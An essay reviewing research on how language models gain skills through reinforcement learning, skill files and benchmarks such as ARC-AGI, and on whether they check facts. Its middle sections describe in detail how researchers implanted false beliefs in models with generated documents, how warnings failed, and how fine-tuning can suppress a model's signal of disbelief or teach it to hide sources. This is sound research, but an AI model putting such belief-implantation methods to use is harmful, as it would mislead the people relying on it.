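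Ericsson and two colleagues asked violin students in Berlin how much they had practised alone. By age 18, the best students had averaged 7,410 hours, the good ones 5,301, and those training to be music teachers 3,420. Ericsson concluded that practice accounts for most of the differences in skill that people attribute to talent.

Researchers disagree about how much deliberate practice explains differences in performance. In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined the results of 88 studies. They found that deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music and 18% in sport, but only 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. Ericsson objected that many of these studies had counted activities without a teacher or immediate feedback. In 2019 he and Kyle Harwell applied the original definition more strictly and found that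 deliberate practice accounted for 29% of the variation overall, or 61% after correcting for measurement error.

In the same year, Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated the violin study. Practice explained about a quarter of the differences in skill, and the best players had practised no more than the good ones. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found that some chess players reached master level after about 3,000 hours of practice, while one needed more than 23,000. Practice is clearly necessary, but people seem to gain very different amounts from it. The correlations may even overstate the effect of practice, since children who improve quickly have more reason to keep going.

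### Mistakes, exercises and attempts

A music teacher can tell a student which finger was late, even if the student makes the same mistake every time. In reinforcement learning, the model gets only a score for each attempt, so training has to compare better attempts with worse ones to correct a mistake. For *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built 1,877 invented cases of faulty AI training runs for a model to diagnose. After fine-tuning on 1,200 correct diagnoses, the model scored 0.785 on the hard cases. Reinforcement learning after that gave no detectable improvement on familiar kinds of case and only 0.33 points out of 100 on unfamiliar ones. Most of the remaining errors were the same in every attempt, which probably left little to compare.

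In both kinds of practice, someone other than the learner usually chooses the exercises, and the best ones are moderately difficult. With eight attempts per problem, a model that succeeds half the time will almost always produce both successes and failures to learn from. If it succeeds 1% of the time, only about 8% of sets of eight attempts will contain a success. A good music teacher likewise picks a piece slightly harder than what the student can already play, and can change it after one bad lesson. Developers can also filter problems by difficulty, but ordinary training gives the model whichever problem comes next in the dataset.

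The training program also needs a great many attempts. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues used 1,024 attempts for every update, eight at each of 128 problems. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used 768 per update in *RL Grokking Recipe*, and their model suddenly mastered a type of puzzle after about 450 updates. That is about 350,000 attempts at 742 puzzles, or more than 460 each. People also need many attempts to become experts. A violinist who plays one short passage every ten seconds for 7,410 hours plays about 2.7 million. But she learns a whole repertoire from them, and a person probably wouldn't need hundreds of attempts at each of several hundred similar puzzles to master that type.

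### Whether the training creates skills

Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything it could not already do. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts.

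Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while lowering the share of problems it solves in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 5%, and training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 17.5% to 45%. But given 128 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model could solve only A. In one of the actual training runs, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved in 256 attempts kept falling.

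The base models could reach correct answers by valid reasoning, so lucky guesses do not explain their success. Yue and colleagues checked a base model's working on 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The base model also gave a high probability to the solutions that its trained version wrote. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, let a model solve problems that its own base model could not.

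Newer studies agree that much of the gain from training is in reliability. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a small test on Qwen3-14B in which training raised single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, but the base model solved more problems than the trained model when both had 64 attempts at each. The paper calls this result decisive, which is too strong a claim for a test of one model on one set of problems.

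*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) is a larger study of the models that developers now usually start from, which already write long chains of thought. It compared 20 trained models with their starting points on physics and mathematics, and split each gain into three parts. Finishing means answering before the token limit, reliability means being right more often among finished answers, and reach means solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse cases.

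Under tight length limits, 82% of the change in scores came from models finishing more of their answers. Yang picked problems on which the trained models had done better with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, scoring 68% against the starting models' 44%. Given about 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%. When models had enough room to finish, most of the gain came from more reliably solving problems that the starting models could already solve some of the time. Solving problems that the starting models could not solve added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, by sampling more answers or reading the working, and the finding held for only 3.5% of them.

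These results describe what ordinary training usually does, but Sun and colleagues show that it can do more. Their puzzles are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented new puzzles and a programming language for the game, so no solution could have been in the training text. One type of puzzle asks for a factory that accepts any tape containing a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved none of the 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each.

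Ordinary training failed here too, because every attempt scored zero. The researchers began instead by giving partial credit for each test that a program passed, so a program that passed six tests out of ten scored 0.6. Complete solutions were still rare, at less than 1% of attempts, but the researchers could now go back to rewarding only those. Accuracy barely changed for about 450 updates, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%, much like the delayed generalisation in small networks. The base model could evidently write programs that passed some tests, so the skill had some basis in what the model could already do. But a rise from no successes in 12,800 attempts to near-perfect accuracy is hard to describe as greater reliability.

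### Combining skills

A new skill may also be a new combination of old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model functions that change strings of letters. If f reverses a string and g moves each letter one place along the alphabet, then g(f("cat")) is "ubd". Once the model knew the separate functions, reinforcement learning on combinations of them taught it to work out unseen combinations, including longer ones. The ability also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data did not produce these results.

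In their summary, Yuan and colleagues object that the pass@k evidence holds only for tasks on which the base model already does well. If a base model can solve nearly every problem in 256 attempts, training can add little. The objection is fair, and results on Manufactoria support it.

Other experiments at first seem to contradict these results. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but did not reliably combine them. On problems that needed a new strategy, its accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. But Yuan and colleagues also found that training on the separate functions alone did not teach a model to combine them. The difference lies mainly in the exercises. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second needs the answer to the first, then tested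 them on chains of three:

| Weights in the model | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs as well |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) suggests that a combined task puts the model in situations that never come up when it practises the parts, such as carrying a result from one kind of step to another or merging two earlier results. Perfect accuracy on every part therefore doesn't guarantee success on the whole. Kong and colleagues likewise found that when they left a skill out of the reinforcement learning, practising it in isolation did not repair the gap, but practising combinations that used it did. A pianist who can play each hand's part separately faces a similar problem when she first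 puts them together.

A model still has to solve some combinations of skills before reinforcement learning can improve on them. On string tasks that apply four functions in a row, *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that accuracy stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. When the model was first given supervised training on combinations, it reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%.

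Some kinds of combination also stay difficult. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which a player combines a set of numbers to reach a target. Their models generalised to more numbers than they had trained on and to new forms of solution. They mastered balanced expressions such as (3 + 5) × (7 − 4) before deeply nested ones, and remained weak on those nested to the right, such as 3 + (5 × (7 − 4)), possibly because a model writing from left to right has to commit to the 3 before it has worked out the rest.

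Together, the experiments suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing skills more reliable, and creates new ones when the exercises require them and some attempts earn a reward. Making a skill more reliable is still learning. A violinist who goes from playing a passage correctly one time in ten to nine times in ten has learned something, even though her "reach" is zero by Yang's definition.

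### Choosing what to practise

People also set themselves exercises. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared how 175 people and five language models chose what to practise in a potion-brewing game. Each of the six potions had a fixed recipe of two or four ingredients in a certain order. On each of 144 turns, the player picked a potion, tried a recipe and found out whether it worked. Players then took a surprise test on all six potions. The models could learn only from the record of earlier turns in their prompts.

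| | Correct while learning | Correct on the test | Chose the same potion again |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |

(The fifth model, Centaur, which its developers had fine-tuned on psychology experiments, scored 26% while learning and 17% on the test.)

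GPT-5 and Qwen3 typically found one recipe that worked and kept making it. Both models had a median test score of about 17%, which is what someone who knew one recipe out of six would score. People gradually worked out more recipes and then seemed to rehearse them by making each potion in turn. Nobody had told them about the test or offered them a reward for learning the recipes, so they appear to have wanted to know them.

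This limit does not apply to all language models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly every recipe and cycled through them much as people did. GPT-5's low score also reflects its actions more than its ability to learn, and repeating a success is sensible for a player who thinks success is the aim. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in the main experiment, but prompting it to reason step by step raised its test score only to 32%. Newer models may behave differently, although the conclusions also held for GPT-5.4 when it played the same on-screen version as the people.

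### Gaining a skill after release

A released model's weights normally stay fixed, so it can gain a skill only if something outside the weights changes or its developers train it again. The simplest method, used in the potion game, is to keep earlier attempts in the prompt, but the skill then lasts only as long as the conversation. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) surveys more lasting methods. A system can store notes outside the model and look them up later, or keep records of past successes and failures to guide its next attempt. Developers can also change the weights, but the new knowledge is then harder to inspect or delete, and the training can make the model forget what it learned before.

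A skill file is a stored set of instructions for a type of task. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill by four parts: when it applies, what to do, when to stop, and how other programs can call it. A skill for filing expenses might apply whenever a user uploads a receipt, list the steps for reading it and filling in the form, and stop once the form has a confirmation number. Without such a file, a system has to work out how to fix a bug from scratch, even if it has fixed the same kind a hundred times.

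Jiang and colleagues call skill files procedural memory because they contain know-how, but by psychologists' definitions they are closer to the instructions a learner driver recites. Anyone can read a skill file, its contents can be false, and the model has to reread it each time it uses the skill. Unlike a practised skill, it can also be copied to another system in seconds. This is useful but risky, and attackers have already put nearly 1,200 malicious skills on one marketplace.

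Models cannot yet reliably write their own skill files. Jiang and colleagues cite the benchmark SkillsBench, where files curated by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while files that models wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. Testing and revising the files seems to help. *SkillForge* (2026) describes a system that writes skills from its own attempts, reviews those that seem to be failing, and revises them where necessary. The researchers gave skills developed with a 4-billion-weight model to a 30-billion-weight model, without training the larger model further. On AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the larger model scored 27.4 with early skills and 32.9 with later ones.

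Another option is to store what each step requires. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) uses the game Minecraft as its main example. A diamond axe needs diamonds, mining diamonds needs an iron pickaxe, and so on down to materials that a player can simply pick up. A model may have learned all these facts and still plan the steps in the wrong order. A stored map of the dependencies lets a program reject a step whose requirements the player hasn't met. But the map can also be wrong, because a language model usually has to extract it from written guides.

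### Skill-acquisition efficiency

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy it with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. In simplified form, his measure for each task is:

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

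The difficulty of generalising is how far the test differs from what the learner has practised. If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

The ARC-AGI tests, which Chollet began, are meant to measure this. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to act to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions this takes the player compared with a person. People can solve all the games. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at release, scored 0.50%, according to results revised in April by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

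On September 3, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game, passes on its actions and manages the record of what has happened. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, so ARC Prize treats it as the figure to compare with others. The higher score came from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. The model can learn a new game only from its record of earlier moves, so its score depends heavily on how the software keeps that record. The higher score therefore reflects the model and OpenAI's software together, and the difference between the two scores does not show progress over time.

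Even the lower score is a very large gain in six months, and the claim that language models cannot work out unfamiliar games by trial and error is no longer plausible. But ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a player takes inside a game, while Chollet's formula also gives a lower score to players who knew more beforehand. Before its first move, GPT-6 Astra had trained on far more text than any person could read, and probably had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so a person who solved the same game in the same number of moves would score higher under Chollet's formula.

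## Whether models check facts

A model could check a statement at three points. During training, it could learn less from text that conflicts with what it has already learned. When answering, it could compare a possible answer with its stored knowledge, or detect that it has stored nothing relevant. With a search tool, it could also compare the answer with outside sources. A model might do one of these well and another not at all.

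### What the loss rewards

Suppose ten training texts are identical except that seven assert A and three assert B, and only one of the two can be true. If the model gives A a probability of p and B the rest, its average loss where the texts differ is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). This is lowest, at 0.61, when p = 0.7. Giving A a probability of 0.99 would raise the loss to 1.39, even if A were true. The losses would be the same if B were true, because they depend only on the model's probabilities and how often the texts assert each claim.

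Truth can still have an indirect advantage, because people who are right agree with one another, while people who are wrong often make different mistakes. Krestnikov (2026) measured this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

A model can give the correct answer a higher probability than any single wrong one without having a preference for truth. If half the answers in the training text are correct and the rest are split evenly among five errors, a model that merely copies these frequencies gives 50% to the correct answer and 10% to each wrong one. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the possible wrong answers. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59% of the total. When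 the errors all followed one false rule, the correct solution got 49%, and models with up to 3 billion weights showed the same contrast. When the false rule outnumbered the correct one by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false rule in 72% of pairs.

These were small models trained on artificial problems, and two experiments failed to explain the preference. Whatever the explanation, a model that always outputs its most probable answer can be right more often than its training texts, provided that their errors vary. This doesn't work for a popular myth, because people tend to repeat it in the same form.

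### Learning which sources to trust

Training text also contains signs of which sources are reliable. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether a model can learn to use these signs. The researchers gave famous people random aliases and wrote definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a meaningless tag that stands for a source.

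The experiment had two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions with two different tags, and on questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always agreed with definitions that had one tag and always contradicted those that had the other.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, again with both tags but without any questions.

The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. It answered more accurately when the definition had the reliable tag, although it had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. The first stage had changed how much the model drew on later training text when it answered questions.

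The effect was small. It became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and grew with model size. The exception was that when models were asked directly whom an alias stood for, definitions with a completely new tag worked better than those with the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain. Even where the effect holds, the model is discounting a source rather than comparing the claim with other evidence.

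### Implanting false beliefs

A stronger test is to train a model on a claim that contradicts what it has already learned. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not*, training a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B on each of 24 false facts. For each fact, another language model generated 40,000 documents that presented it as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The documents were about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens per fact. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web documents.

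The facts fell into four classes:

| Class | Example of a false fact |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Blatant falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

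Slocum and colleagues say a model believes a claim if it treats the claim as it treats knowledge from pretraining. They first tested whether models used implanted claims in related work. One model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Except for the blatant falsehoods, the models consistently acted on the implanted facts in practical tasks, and the facts also affected estimates several steps removed from them. The facts carried over to other languages too, though all the documents were in English.

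The researchers then tested the beliefs in three ways. They told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the false fact, and had a second model argue against it over four turns. Most plausible falsehoods persisted through all three tests, and some models tried to persuade their opponent. Models gave up blatant falsehoods more easily. For example, the model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

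Finally, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to label statements as true or false. For most of the facts, the probes labelled the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers looked for any direction in its activity that separated implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They could separate most of the falsehoods this way, but none of the claims about events after the training data and only two of the five about earlier events.

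More reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason, was told to look for contradictions and wrote up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. It switched between the false and the true version partway through in at most about 10% of cases. In one answer, it wrote in its reasoning that 350°F is the common advice for cakes, but still settled on 450°F, the figure from its more recent training.

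Earlier knowledge did protect a model. The probability it gave a false claim beforehand predicted fairly well how deeply it would absorb the claim. This fits gradual weight updates, since a fact reinforced by a lot of training is harder to displace. The same effect would protect an error that the model had learned thoroughly. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones.

### Documents that announce they are false

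In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues began every document with a warning that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version of the warning also identified the false parts. These warnings weakened the models' belief in the blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on their belief in the others.

When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models detected the disclaimer and identified the contents as false. But during training, the loss still rewarded predicting the false sentences that came after the disclaimer. The models could in principle have learned those sentences only as text that appears below a warning, but apparently they mostly did not.

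How credible the documents looked did not matter much either. Models believed them about equally whether they cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. This counts against relying on the learned trust that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found, although each of their tags was always right or always wrong, while the institutions in these documents had no such record.

One method did prevent belief. Researchers trained a model on conversations in which it was told that the facts were false but that it should pretend they were true. The model stopped asserting the facts once the researchers removed these instructions. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. This explanation is plausible but untested.

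These experiments fine-tuned models on documents that never presented the opposing case. That makes the experiments more like a propaganda campaign than ordinary pretraining, where true and false accounts usually appear together. They show that training does little to stop a model from learning a plausible falsehood that is repeated often and consistently, but not that a single false web page can change what a model asserts.

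### False facts in the prompt

A claim in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model still has the knowledge to contradict it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in a labelled section of the prompt and studied how Qwen3-8B responded. When the original model went along with a false fact, it nearly always named the prompt as its source.

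They then fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in that section, and tested it with facts it had not seen. They counted how often it acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt:

| False facts in the fine-tuning | Share of answers treating a new false fact as the model's own knowledge |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 86% |

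These results are for simple questions. When a user pushed back, the fine-tuned model abandoned the fact more readily than models trained on documents about that one fact.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model. Their method translates activity in the middle layers into the words it would tend to produce, and they counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, the count was well above normal when the prompt contained a false fact. In the fine-tuned model, it was about as low as for a true fact. So the original model registers a conflict between its prompt and its stored knowledge, and fine-tuning can remove that signal.

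The researchers also used reinforcement learning to penalise any mention of the prompt as a source, even in the chain of thought. They warn that this may have taught the model to stop mentioning the source without changing what it believes.

### Signals of knowing and not knowing

Detecting a conflict is useful only if it affects the answer. The best evidence that an internal signal can affect a model's answer comes from questions about people. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered basketball when Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but said it did not know when they asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up.

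In rough outline, a group of features that lead the model to decline is active by default when a user asks a question. Features that respond to familiar names suppress that group, and the model then answers. When the researchers artificially activated these features for the name Michael Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

*Do I Know This Entity?* found similar signals in another model, for films as well as athletes. Strengthening one signal made the model refuse questions it could otherwise answer, and strengthening the other made it invent details about unfamiliar subjects. The signals were identified in the base model, before it was trained as a chat assistant, but they also controlled refusals in the chat version, so fine-tuning seems to have put an existing signal to a new use.

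This refutes the strict claim that models never check facts, because an internal signal determines whether the model asserts an answer, and reversing the signal reverses the decision. But the check is crude, because a name can be familiar to the model even when it hasn't stored the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he had not written. Presumably his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model had not stored the titles of his papers.

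A model's stated confidence is a weaker signal than these internal ones. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models used hedges such as "probably" or "I think" in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Of the unhedged answers, 40.2% were wrong, compared with about 44% of all attempted answers, a rate implied by the other figures.

Some of the questions left out information needed to answer them, such as which of several people the user meant. The models sometimes asked for clarification. They answered 471 of these questions, but stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information in only 5.7% of those answers.

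### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give two explanations for why models confidently state made-up facts, one about pretraining and the other about later training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Their first argument starts from the fact that any language model can also serve as a classifier. To judge whether a statement is valid, one checks whether the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The test set is half valid statements and half random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

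error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − V/E − δ

V is the largest number of valid responses to any question, E is the smallest number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. A model is calibrated if the statements it rates as 70% likely to be true are true about 70% of the time. A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so V/E is about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 10% of the statements, at least 19.5% minus δ of what it generates will be wrong. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model miscalibrated in this way could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities.

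Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many it will have missed using Alan Turing's method, in which the share of a sample that appears exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if every training text is true.

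Even so, invention is avoidable. A system that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never invent anything, though it would predict text poorly. Developers can train a model to decline to answer, so the second argument is needed to explain why it still guesses.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten popular benchmarks gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake and stating the confidence threshold t in the instructions. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would on average lose a point by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), while one that is 95% sure would gain half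 a point.

Benchmarks affect models indirectly, by influencing what developers choose to optimise. But reinforcement learning often uses the same scoring, which then directly affects the model's weights. In 2025, OpenAI compared two of its models on a set of short factual questions without search. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and only 26% wrongly, because it declined to answer the other 52%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher.

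### Correcting an answer without new information

Asking a model to check its answer can help only if the model has information it did not use the first time. DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" has two or three Ds, probably because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than as individual letters. The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one. Reasoning would not help a model recover a birthday it never learned.

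Early attempts at self-correction went badly even on problems that reasoning can solve. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review its answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89% after two. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the model from revising correct answers, accuracy rose to 97.5%. The model could often fix mistakes that the answer key identified, but it could not reliably identify them itself.

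GPT-4 is now out of date, and developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models that often recheck their steps. In 2025 Ken Tsui tested 14 models without such training on errors planted in either the user's message or the model's own earlier text. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own text that they could correct in a user's. Adding the word "Wait" removed most of this difference. The models could therefore check their own text but seldom did, presumably because their training examples contained few people catching their own mistakes.

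Software can also check a model's answers by asking the same question several times. Someone who asks for a person's birthday three times and gets three different dates can infer that the model is guessing. Researchers have built detectors that work this way, but these detectors miss errors the model has learned well enough to repeat, such as a 450°F oven temperature for a cake.

### Looking things up

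Search helps with facts that a model cannot work out. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with extended thinking got 40% of a set of hard factual questions wrong without search. With search, 4.8% of its responses to typical ChatGPT requests had a major factual error. Search accounts for only some of that difference, because most people don't ask hard trivia questions. A fair test would give one model the same questions with and without search.

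Journalists found many more problems in answers about the news. In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 22 broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants. Of these answers, 20% had major accuracy problems and 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions. Newer models have replaced all the models tested in both studies, so neither study gives a current rate.

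A search tool gives the model sources to check its answer against, but the model still has to do the checking. It may pick an unreliable page, misread a good one or cite a page that does not support the answer. If the search finds nothing useful, the incentive to guess remains.

### How people accept and reject claims

People do not check everything they read either. In 1990 the psychologists Daniel Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone tested Spinoza's idea that people accept a claim in the act of understanding it and need a further step to reject it. Descartes had thought that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to believe it.

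Participants read statements about invented words, such as "A monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone interrupted them just afterwards, and they had to press a button. They later identified 55% of the false statements as false when they had not been interrupted, but only 35% when they had, usually remembering the rest as true. Interruptions had no such effect on the true statements. This is what one would expect if people accept a claim before labelling it false, and distraction can prevent the labelling.

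Later experiments found limits to automatic acceptance. In 2005 Uri Hasson and colleagues showed that interruptions did no harm when it was informative to learn that a statement was false. Learning that a man does not own a television tells people something about him, but learning that "a monishna is a star" is false gives them nothing to remember. In 2009 Tobias Richter and colleagues found that people with relevant knowledge could reject false statements even when distracted. When Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder told participants beforehand which sources always lied, the participants remembered false statements as false just as well as they remembered true ones as true. People seem to accept claims automatically when they have no knowledge to test them against and little reason to care.

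The resemblance to implanted beliefs is fairly close, since prior knowledge protects both people and models more against blatant falsehoods than plausible ones. But an advance warning worked much better for Nadarevic and Erdfelder's participants than for Llama. A person can use the warning while reading, whereas training adjusts the model's weights without letting it reason about what the warning means.

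Repetition also makes claims more believable to people, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Ratings of repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of new ones did not rise. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found the effect even for statements that people knew enough to reject, such as one claiming that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots. The usual explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Repetition affects what a language model asserts more directly, because each repetition in training raises the probability the model assigns to the statement itself.

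People also forget where they learned things. Marcia Johnson and colleagues argued that most memories don't include a record of their source. People infer the source from qualities such as vividness, a process psychologists call source monitoring, and they often get it wrong. In a 2005 study by Ian Skurnik and colleagues, older adults were told that certain health claims were false. Three days later they misremembered 28% of these claims as true if they had heard the correction once, and 40% if they had heard it three times. The claims had become familiar while the corrections faded from memory. Later studies have found this backfire effect less often.

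A model can track a claim's source much better when the claim is in its prompt, where the words and their origin are both still available. After training on a claim, a model may retain the claim but lose the warning that came with it, as Llama did. It then has even less information for judging the claim than Skurnik's participants, who could sometimes remember hearing the correction.

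## Whether a top-level process coordinates the work

A cook who chops and fries perfectly can still serve a bad dinner if she coordinates the work badly. To cook for six, she has to keep the menu in mind for two hours, leave out her usual nuts because one guest is allergic, switch between the sauce and the oven, plan backwards from the time of the meal, and notice burned rice in time to boil potatoes instead.

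A process that coordinated a language model's work would have to perform the same executive functions as in people: hold a goal, suppress a strong but unsuitable response (inhibitory control), switch between tasks, plan, and notice errors and change course. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) looked for existing tests of these functions in language models and found none for inhibitory control. Other researchers have adapted the tests that psychologists use on people.

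### The central executive

In 1974 the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch divided working memory into a store for speech sounds, a store for visual and spatial information, and a central executive that directs attention and manages the stores. Baddeley later explained the executive with an idea from Donald Norman and Tim Shallice. In their account, familiar situations trigger routine actions, and people normally carry out the most strongly triggered one. When that action would be wrong, a supervisory system intervenes by strengthening an alternative. If it doesn't, someone driving to the shops on a Saturday may take the turning for work.

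Critics objected that the central executive only gives the problem a name. If the executive decides when to switch tasks, a theory still has to explain how it decides. Putting another decision-maker inside it raises the same question again. Philosophers call such an inner agent a homunculus, Latin for "little man". Baddeley largely accepted the objection. He defended the executive as a placeholder for jobs nobody had yet explained, and tried to break it into separate abilities.

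In 2000 Akira Miyake and colleagues gave 137 students nine tasks, three each for switching between tasks, updating working memory and inhibiting a response. The correlations between the three abilities ranged from 0.42 to 0.63. The abilities therefore overlap, but treating them as one ability fitted the scores less well than treating them as three. People may have several control processes, with none directing the rest.

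Control can also fail while other abilities survive. In 1991 Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal-lobe damage who did well on intelligence tests but could not organise a simple list of errands. People who doubt that language models have a coordinating process often have a similar pattern in mind.

### Card sorting and flankers

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number of symbols without knowing which rule applies, and hears after each card whether the choice was right. The rule changes without warning. Brenda Milner found in 1963 that patients with certain frontal-lobe damage often kept using the old rule even after hearing it was wrong.

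de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, turned this test into a text conversation with 102 cards and a new rule every 10 to 15 cards. Adults typically work out a new rule in about two trials and get 70–80% of cards right. The table gives the scores of six open models from 2024, averaged over 30 versions of the prompt.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
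|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion weights) | 27% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) | 43% | 39% |
| Qwen2 (7 and 72 billion) | 44% | 40% |

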